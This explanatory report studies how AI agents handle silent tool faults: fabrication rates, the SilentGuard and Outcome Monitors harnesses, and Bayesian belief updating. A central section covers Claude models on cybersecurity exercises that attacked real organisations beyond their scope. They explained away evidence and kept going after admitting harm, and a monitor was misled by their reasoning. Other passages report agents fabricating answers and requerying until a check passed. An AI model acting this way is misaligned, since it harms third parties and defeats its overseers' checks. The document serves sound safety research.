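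Even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in only 5.5% of all runs, did so in 27.2% of runs with partial data. The figures for partial data are probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, there was nothing for the fault to remove or alter.

Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool call fail in three ways to check that the returned content was responsible for the fabrication. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned a refusal.

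When a call kept failing visibly, agents that retried it three or more times invented an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts bad data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. Too few agents repeated the call to show whether doing so would have helped.

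The researchers then added a monitor with two parts. A second, stronger model reviews the agent's steps once an error has appeared and can suggest a different approach. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output, and recalculates sums, averages and counts. If the answer fails, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. But when tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 monitored runs with this fault, the monitor never acted because no error appeared. Its recalculation couldn't help much, since adding up the same incomplete rows gives the same wrong total. The level alarms at Buncefield similarly relied on readings from the faulty gauge.

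### Does more reasoning help?

Two experiments seem to conflict on whether an agent catches more faults if it reasons first. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, with ordinary models from the same three families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally well. Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents' steps. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

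Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, whereas *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared a lot of reasoning with a little, because its prompt told every model to work step by step. Both results could be right if a short check helps but further reasoning doesn't.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) provides some evidence that extra thinking does not help models complete tasks with silent faults. Two models were given a budget of 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) for extra thinking on such tasks. They completed 27 of 160 tasks both with and without it.

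The experiments also measured different things. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* judged whether an agent had noticed a fault by what it wrote, so an agent that spotted a bad value and worked around it without saying so counted as having missed it. Kaynar and colleagues would have counted the same agent as a success. The experiments also used different faults. Thinking longer may help a model notice that a table is truncated, but it may not help the model notice that a number is 30% too high.

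The finding that reasoning models notice less is fairly weak because it rests on only three pairs of models, one of which showed a much larger difference than the others. Several lines of evidence make a stronger case that extra reasoning isn't a reliable defence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in four models that were judging how far to trust a source. In both modes, the models treated specious numbers much like plausible ones. Reasoning works on the information already in the conversation, and a plausible count from a service that ignored a filter may contain no clue that it is wrong.

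### Counting the records that don't match

The harness can obtain a clue by asking the service another question. Suppose that a catalogue holds 400 tissue samples, of which 120 come from tumours. A query for tumour samples should return 120. The negated query, for samples that are not from tumours, should return 280, because every sample belongs to exactly one of the two groups:

matching + not matching = total

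120 + 280 = 400

If the service ignores the tumour filter, it returns 400 to both queries, which add up to 800 when the total is 400. If every count is one too high, the two queries give 121 + 281 = 402, while the total comes back as 401. In both cases the harness detects an error without knowing the right answer. Dip and colleagues call this relation the count identity. It is an invariant, a property that must hold whenever the service works correctly, and it plays much the same role as the mass balance did for the tank.

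If a query has several conditions, the harness tests each one while keeping the others fixed. Suppose the agent requests the number of tumour samples that passed quality control, and 90 of the 120 did. The harness also requests the number that did not pass (30) and the total number of tumour samples (120), then checks that the first two counts add up to the total. If the service ignores the quality filter, all three counts are 120, so the first two add up to 240 instead of 120. Each condition needs two extra queries, so a question with three conditions needs six.

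Dip and colleagues built this check into a harness called SilentGuard, which handles a count as follows:

1. The harness runs the agent's query and the extra queries.
2. If the counts don't add up, it repeats the call once, in case the fault was temporary.
3. If they still don't add up, it removes the count from the result. It tells the agent to query in a different way or answer that the count cannot be determined.
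4. It accepts a final answer only if the count came from a query that passed the check and had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

Without the rule about conditions in step 4, an agent could drop the filter that failed and report a verified answer to an easier question.

SilentGuard also has two simpler checks. The parameter check rejects a request if it uses a name that isn't on the API's published list. The value-swap check changes a filter's value, for example from "human" to "mouse", and flags the filter if the count stays the same. In the survey of public APIs, the value-swap check caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that services had ignored.

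### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested which parts of this design matter. Seven open models answered 36 counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records. The catalogue returned only counts, and six types of silent fault repeated on every call, so repeating a query could not help. The researchers varied whether evidence from the extra queries was available, whether the agent knew it could abstain (answer that the count cannot be determined), and whether the model or the harness made the final decision.

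| Arrangement | Evidence from extra queries | Agent knows it may abstain | Final say | Wrong answers under faults | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | No | No | Model | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| General caution in the prompt | No | Yes | Model | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| A second model judges each result | No | When blocked | Harness | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Warning | Yes | No | Model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
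| Warning and permission | Yes | Yes | Model | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | Yes | Yes | Harness | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Permission and enforcement had almost no effect without evidence, because a judge given only the query and the count had no basis for blocking wrong counts. When the same judge also received the extra counts and the harness blocked what it flagged, wrong answers fell to 6.1%.

The most surprising row is the one with the warning alone. Agents registered the warning, since their stated confidence dropped from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned it, but they still gave the number. The crew at Three Mile Island also had plenty of evidence, but struggled to work out what it meant. Here the agents were told that the count had failed a test, yet they behaved as though they had to supply a figure.

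Telling agents that they could abstain made a large difference, but the effect varied by model. When agents were given a warning and permission to abstain, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% for the best model to 59% for the worst. When the harness withheld the count, the rate was at most 3.7% for every model.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* suggests that a prompt can be enough when a tool result is visibly unusable, such as "[REDACTED]" where a bank balance should be. In its tests, an instruction to state "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the share of responses with an unsupported value or a false excuse from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model already had evidence of the failure and needed only an acceptable way to report it. In the catalogue experiment, the wrong counts looked normal, so the model needed evidence from the extra queries before it could report a problem.

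Hiding the failed count from the agent also matters. In a variant of SilentGuard, the harness left the number visible but rejected it as an answer. The wrong-answer rate averaged 8.8% and reached 24.8% for one model, because agents often tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported its count.

More capable models had the same difficulty. Without a guard, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulted runs, compared with at most 1.4% with SilentGuard. With a warning and permission to abstain, one version gave wrong counts in only 2.3% of runs, but the other two still did so in 35.9% and 45.1%. When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models refused to answer most of the time. OpenAI has since released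 newer models, but greater capability alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because the tool result contains no evidence of the error.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Under faults, it reported in 95.8% of runs that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the counts it withheld were right. One of the six faults made the service ignore the word "not", so the original count was still correct but the negated query used to check it returned a wrong result.

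Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Dip and colleagues score each method as:

score = correct answers − λ × wrong answers

Here λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. With no guard the score is 16.4 − 74.0λ, and with SilentGuard it is 2.4 − 1.7λ. The scores are equal at λ = 14.0 / 72.3, or about 0.19, so SilentGuard does better if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good, as it does in most uses. If a quarter of runs are faulty, an unguarded agent answers 90% of questions and gets 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard it answers 67% and gets 3.3% wrong.

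The extra queries roughly doubled the time for a faulted run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the text the model processed. Dip and colleagues found that the harness could catch just as many faults if it stopped at the first failed condition, which cuts the average number of extra queries on a faulty result from 5.2 to 2.3.

More seriously, some faults preserve the identity. Suppose that 120 of the 400 samples are in batch 1 and 30 are in batch 10, and the service matches any batch number that begins with 1. It returns 150 for batch 1 and 250 for everything else. These add up to 400, so the wrong count passes the check. The identity can also fail when nothing is wrong. If 10 samples have no batch number, the service may leave them out of both counts, which then add up to 390.

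To see how much this matters, the researchers wrote six new types of fault after finishing the design and ran the harness without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, while correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that the count check could not detect. At these rates, withholding answers is worthwhile only if λ is above about 0.54.

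Dip and colleagues had the harness recalculate failed counts by another route instead of withholding them. On the six new faults, this gave 79 correct answers, compared with 41 for SilentGuard, but also 102 wrong ones, compared with 53. The harness marked 49 wrong repairs as verified, which would have given a user more reason to trust them than ordinary answers.

The harness can check that each record in a returned list matches the filter, but this won't reveal a record that the service never sent. With SilentGuard, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5% on fault types that the researchers wrote after the design was final, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%.

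Results were more encouraging on real services, though not because of the count identity. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine public APIs in which one filter had the wrong name. Without a guard, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct. The parameter check alone did about as well, with 21.0% wrong. It turned the silent fault into an explicit error, and for several services the error listed the valid names, so agents could correct the query instead of giving up. Developers should therefore add this check first when an API publishes its parameters.

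The parameter check can't help if a parameter's name is right but its value is wrong. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave dates in the wrong format, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. The full SilentGuard, which included the value-swap check, cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct because it mostly abstained.

### Advising the agent instead

Panthi and Abdelfattah's system warns the agent about suspect results and lets it decide whether to act on the warning. The system learns rules, called outcome contracts, from records of fault-free runs. For example, it may learn that the order number in a response always matches the one in the request, that prices are positive, or that one date never comes before another. If a result breaks a rule, the system leaves the result visible and adds a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools that might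 supply the information.

The test used 80 multi-step tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, in which faults were silent and alternative tools were available. Across four models, agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the notes and 90 (28.1%) with them. A fifth model, from another company, improved from 5 to 20 of 80.

The improvement seems to have come from the list of other tools, which showed agents where else to look. With the warning alone, agents did no better than with no note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A generic caution worked about as well as a description of the broken rule, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points.

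The rules catch only the kinds of fault they can describe. Someone who had not seen the rule types wrote test faults based on real incidents. The system detected about 46% of them, and task completion did not improve. For one model, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in ordinary-looking text. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, false alarms in the notes accompanied five extra successes and five extra failures.

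When Dip and colleagues tried their own version of Outcome Monitors on the catalogue questions, 72.2% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% with no guard. The rules flagged only 3.5% of faulted runs, because a wrong count is still a positive whole number in the right field. This is reasonable evidence against using learned rules to catch ignored filters, but it is a poor test of advice in general, because the catalogue was the only source for the count and a note could not direct the agent to a better one.

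On ToolMaze the two approaches were much closer. SilentGuard had no exact checks there, so it used learned rules and only gave warnings. Agents using SilentGuard completed 36.0% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 30.5% for those using Outcome Monitors. The advantage came from repeating suspect calls, which cleared faults that occurred only once. SilentGuard did worse on fault-free tasks, with 52.5% completed compared with 57.1%.

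Sending every call twice cleared one-time faults even more often, completing 60.4% of the tasks with such faults, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard, so it is suitable only for calls that read information without changing anything.

SilentGuard combines the two approaches in a reasonable way. If a learned rule has held in n fault-free examples, the harness estimates its false-alarm rate as 1 / (n + 2). It blocks a result that breaks the rule only if this rate is 1% or less, and otherwise gives a warning. A rule with 50 examples has an estimated rate of 1.9%, so it produces a warning, and it would need 98 examples to block a result. The count identity and the parameter check need no examples, because they follow from what a correct service must do.

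## Giving up a belief that the evidence contradicts

Detecting an anomaly helps an agent only if the agent then changes its state estimate. In the catalogue experiment, agents often reported a count even after the harness had warned them about it. An agent can also explain away each surprising reading as it arrives, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, and never notice how much evidence has built up.

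### How evidence adds up

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the tank's gauge works, which means odds of 99 to 1. It then makes ten observations that don't quite fit, and each is three times likelier if the gauge is broken. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each one:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the belief is true) / (chance if it is false)

Here, each observation divides the odds by three.

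| Observations | Odds that the gauge works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 for |
| 1 | 33 to 1 for |
| 3 | 3.7 to 1 for |
| 5 | 2.5 to 1 against |
| 10 | About 600 to 1 against |

After the first observation, the agent is right to keep believing that the gauge works, but it should carry the lowered odds forward to the second observation instead of resetting them to 99 to 1. If it checks only whether each observation is compatible with a working gauge, it will find that all ten are and stay at 99 to 1. It should check how much more likely each observation would be if the gauge were broken than if it were working.

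A small bias in how the agent weighs each observation can have nearly the same effect. If it treats each one as 1.2 times more likely if the gauge is faulty, instead of three times, then after ten observations the odds are still 16 to 1 that the gauge works.

The agent can become more careful before the gauge is more likely broken than working. After three observations there is already a 21% chance that the gauge is broken, which is too high for an action that could flood the building.

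The calculation assumes the observations are independent. If all ten came from one faulty flow meter, they would count as roughly one observation, and the odds would still be about 33 to 1 in favour of the gauge.

### Four exercises with a live connection

Four incidents with the Claude family of language models are unusually detailed evidence of how an agent can hold on to a false premise. In each incident, the model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the models took harmful actions against real organisations. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the models had plenty of time to discover the mistake.

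Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the developer's first account, covered three of the incidents. It described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The prompt had given the models a false belief that was arguably reasonable to hold. The account also noted that such exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. By Bayes' rule, a detail that is about as likely in a simulation as in reality should hardly change the odds that the target is real.

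In September, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added the fourth incident. Anthropic blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. Most of the new evidence concerns Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried the company most.

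### The same evidence, with and without its context

The researchers showed each tool output from the incident, in isolation, to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as simulated 72% of the time and did not address the question in the other 27%.

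Part of the gap arises because the separate instances answered a direct question and had not read the claim that there was no internet access, while the 1% figure counts the model's unprompted remarks. But even when the model took a position, it called the evidence real only about 1.5% of the time. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 could reasonably call the first few outputs simulated, but not keep doing so for nearly 1,900 actions.

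More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often fresh instances would call a simulated system's output real. If that rate were also 79%, the instances' verdicts would give no information about whether a system was real or simulated.

The model sometimes considered that the internet might be real. At one point it wrote that a web page "smells like the REAL internet" and that its plan would not be acceptable if so. One action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Anthropic reports that one of its reasons was the date on the systems, which was in 2026. That date was correct, and it was no evidence of a simulation, because any accurate clock will show an unfamiliar date to a model whose training data end earlier.

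The model's answers got worse as the run continued. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250, and to almost zero after the harness first condensed the context into a summary, at about action 870. After a second summary, at about action 1,690, it rose again to roughly 40%. A summary adds no evidence about the outside world, so the model's answers seem to have depended heavily on how its context described earlier events.

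### When words change and actions don't

To test what drove Mythos 5's behaviour, the researchers edited the transcript and reran the model from the edit. In one test, they added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of continuations in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, roughly the same rate as before. Adding signs of a simulation made no clear difference to its actions either.

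When the model admitted some chance of real harm, such as 10%, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it dropped that admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

An unambiguous notice worked much better. The researchers added one line to a tool output to say that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never took the harmful step by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

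They also tried a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without this reminder, and when it was included, the result depended on how recently it had appeared.

| Model turns since the reminder | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The reminder was still in the model's context three turns later, and nothing had contradicted it. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model keeps doing something mainly because it is already doing it. The researchers saw the same fading in the other two incidents they studied closely.

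### Four models with different beliefs

The models did not all make the same mistake, and different information stopped them.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What stopped it when researchers replayed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | A line stating that the host was live |
| Internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the target was real |
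| Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | A note that access was prohibited |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Not tested |

The internal research model ran tests to find out where it was, reasoned at length and concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Separate instances judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, but the model described only 31% of it that way during its deliberation.

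An agent that believes it is in an exercise can explain any observation by assuming that the exercise includes a perfect replica of the real world, so it has to allow for how rare such replicas are. Suppose that one exercise in 1,000 includes one. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of an exercise, then sees what looks like the whole internet, should divide its odds by 1,000, which leaves them at about 10 to 1 against.

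Much later, this model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. This may have been luck, although the July account treated it as an encouraging sign. When the researchers replayed the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of continuations. If every further ten actions gave the same independent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might never stop.

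Evidence that the target was real had little effect on whether Opus 4.7 engaged with it. When asked, the model answered that the company was real 89% of the time, but it also answered that it had permission to act 75% of the time. Adding a record of a business several years old left the engagement rate at 67%, compared with 69% without the record. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading of pages. An agent therefore needs to identify which belief its action depends on before it can look for the right evidence.

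The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run, but it also went on to attack an outside system. It raised the possibility that it had reached an unrelated organisation in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

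### Mistaken belief or biased reasoning?

If a mistaken belief fully explained the models' behaviour, evidence against it should have changed both what they wrote and what they did. Opus 4.7 comes closest to this pattern, because its behaviour changed once it had evidence that it lacked permission, though it had been reckless not to check. The later view fits Mythos 5 better, because strong evidence changed its statements but not its actions. Still, its belief that it was in a simulation must have had some influence, since the model stopped after an unambiguous notice.

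A separate incident also supports the later view. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this incident with simulated tools. They stopped Mythos 5 just before it acted against the maintainer of a software project, then edited the summary of its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that going ahead would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it still went ahead in every sample.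 When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models the researchers tested also frequently went ahead in situations where their answers acknowledged real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file shouldn't change the odds. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning should produce some errors in the other direction too,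 so this is good evidence of bias.

The cause of the bias is still unclear. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That could explain why the odds started high, but not why contrary evidence hardly changed them.

### What the investigations cannot settle

None of these methods directly shows what a model believes. A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, and its answers change with the wording of the question. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Edited replays don't rely on the model's account of itself, but they begin partway through a run, so the model may just be continuing the behaviour already in its context.

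Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a sign that those surroundings were real. These tools can produce made-up explanations, so the company treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

Anthropic's replications were simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way, and this time it was correct. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. The difference between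 models is more informative than the rates, and it suggests that the newer models have improved.

The company was assessing its own models, so an outside investigation would be valuable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to carry one out with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings.

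### Recovering without admitting the error

Agents can correct a false belief quite reliably when good evidence is easy to get. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), started from runs in which agents had successfully answered questions that require several searches. It replaced one important tool output with a faulty one, then let the agent continue with working tools. The study included 3,175 of these altered runs, covering three models and six kinds of fault.

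The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, or about five in eight of the recoveries, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases, depending on the conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 71 to 78%. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but they usually didn't notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

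A correct final answer doesn't prove that the agent revised a belief. The agent may never have accepted the false output, or it may have known the answer from training. If the agent does recover but doesn't say so, the false statement stays uncorrected in the transcript, and the error can return when another agent reads the transcript or a program summarises it.

Mythos 5 changed what it said but kept acting as before. Many of these agents changed their answers without mentioning the error. In both cases, the agent's own account did not reliably show whether it had revised its belief.

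Related studies have found other cases where agents fail to update their beliefs. In *Seeing Isn’t Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) use the term "belief inertia" for when agents acting in a physical or simulated environment overlook important information from it. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain tested an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, at poker. Its 1,084 estimates of an opponent's hand were closer overall to the odds based on the cards alone than to the odds that also accounted for the opponent's bets.

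Agents should change a belief by as much as the evidence justifies. Making them easier to persuade would not achieve this, because the new evidence may be wrong. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to interpret images. In 309 cases the agent's first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, and the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%).

### Practices that could help

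**An agent can state in advance what would refute its premise.** For example, it could record that it believes its network is isolated, and that a reply from any outside server would show otherwise. This makes it harder to reinterpret the reply once it arrives. None of these studies tested such a list, but one result suggests that a stated commitment is not enough. When the researchers asked the internal research model whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225 it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The harness should therefore check for the listed observations itself and stop the agent if one occurs.

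**A fresh instance could judge the evidence.** The comparison of 79% with 1% shows that a fresh instance can reach a different verdict, but the researchers made this comparison after the event. They did not test whether such a judge could stop an agent during a task, or how often it would stop one needlessly.

The closest test involved a monitor, a second model that reviews an agent's transcript for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. But in the internal research model's run, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. It would be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if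 either version raises an alarm.

**Agents should repeat the check before any irreversible act.** A reminder just before the action stopped Mythos 5 more than twice as often as one three turns earlier, though the researchers tested this only in replays, not as a routine safeguard. The check also has to bring in something new, such as a fresh judge or an external test, because prompting for checks did not help with silent faults in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

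**An acceptable way to stop can help an agent give up a wrong belief.** An agent that has to finish its task has a reason to reject evidence that the task is impossible. In replays, the researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It stopped every time within four turns of finding that its original target was down. When the replay started later, while the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

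**Developers can train agents to accept failure.** Anthropic compared the final version of Mythos 5 with one that had received more training on appropriate boundaries, including tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 with the extra training and 4.1 without it. Anthropic had left some early training of this kind out of Mythos 5, partly because it seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving it out a mistake.

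## Choosing what to do when the data are in doubt

Even an agent that weighs its evidence well must often act before it knows whether a reading is right. Its choice should depend on how likely the reading is to be wrong and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Seven responses, from cheap to expensive

| Response | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measure again | Time, and a fault that comes and goes | A frozen gauge repeats the same wrong value |
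| Use another source | A source that fails for different reasons | One cause, such as ice, affects both sources |
| Continue with wider margins | A limit on how wrong the reading could be | The error keeps growing, as in a drifting gauge |
| Take only reversible actions | Knowledge of which actions the agent can undo, and how quickly | Delay does harm too |
| Enter a fallback mode | A simpler way of operating that does not need the doubtful data | Nobody has practised it, or it secretly needs the same data |
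| Stop | A state that stays safe without any control | The system is in flight, or is blocking a road |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is free, informed and has enough time | The person receives the problem without an explanation |

The order is only rough. A coding agent loses almost nothing by asking its user a question, while an autopilot that hands over control at night in a storm may be taking the riskiest option. Stopping can also have little downside, as when a harness withholds an unverified count or a planner halts an imagined rollout.

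Wider margins work well when the error has a known limit. If the tank overflows at 2 m and its gauge may be wrong by up to 20 cm, the controller can keep operating by treating a reading of 1.80 m as full.

An agent can often start with a reversible action just by doing things in the right order. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller wants to cancel one flight and book another. Seven of the 17 models tested cancelled the first flight before pointing out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Checking the new booking first would have taken almost no effort.

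### When an alarm is worth stopping for

Suppose 0.1% of readings are faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faults but also raises an alarm on 1% of good readings. Out of 100,000 readings, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8.7% of its alarms would indicate real faults.

Suppose also that acting on a bad reading costs 50 and acting on a good one costs nothing. Continuing after an alarm then costs 0.087 × 50 = 4.3 on average. Stopping is better than continuing if:

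chance of a fault > cost of stopping / cost of acting on bad data

If the loss from stopping is 1, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%, so the agent should stop even though the alarm is probably false. If the loss from stopping is 5, the threshold is 10%, and continuing is slightly better.

The agent can also measure again with an independent sensor of the same accuracy, and stop only if the second sensor gives an alarm too. A second alarm raises the chance of a fault from 8.7% to 90%, while a normal result lowers it to 0.5%. In the table, the second measurement counts as a loss of 1, including the delay.

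| Response to the first alarm | Average cost if stopping costs 1 | Average cost if stopping costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Stop | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Measure again, and stop after a second alarm | 1.3 | 1.7 |

So the agent should stop at once in the first case and measure again in the second. The 1.7 is the sum of 1 for the measurement, 0.46 for the 9.2% chance of having to stop, and 0.22 for the 0.43% chance that the second sensor misses a real fault.

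Designers rarely know these losses exactly, but they may not need to. If the loss from stopping is 1, stopping is better than continuing as long as the loss from acting on bad data is more than about 12. If the loss from stopping is 5, the two options are so close that a small error in any figure could change which is better, which is a good reason to gather more information.

### Air France 447

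The calculation applies only when stopping ends the danger. At Three Mile Island, control rods stopped the chain reaction within seconds, but the core still needed cooling for hours. An airliner has to keep flying, so its fallback must be a way of flying without the failed instruments. If the airspeed readings are lost, that means holding a suitable nose angle and engine thrust.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the remaining four and a half minutes of the flight from the flight recorders.

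The autopilot and then the automatic throttle disconnected. The flight computers switched to a simpler set of control rules that lacked the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in charge. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. A sustained stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. The crew never recovered from the stall, and everyone on board died.

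The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. The engines and controls worked throughout. The aircraft would probably have come through safely if the pilots had kept the nose and thrust steady for that minute.

The flight computers had a check for several probes being blocked at once, and it worked. But the crew's screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, without naming the cause. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. In their simulator training, the airspeed readings had become wrong without the many messages that appeared in the real event.

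The other co-pilot switched the right-hand display to a different air data unit. That unit was also giving wrong speeds, and the original one was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

The stall warning was misleading as well. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in a stall. Lowering the nose was correct, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. The pilot responded at least twice by pulling the nose back up. An alarm system needs to show whether it is silent because there is no danger or because it has no valid data.

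The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. The aircraft was falling fast but was still near the altitude it had been at when he left, so nothing on the display showed that it had climbed in between. The BEA thinks he would have needed to ask what had happened and in what order, but there was no time.

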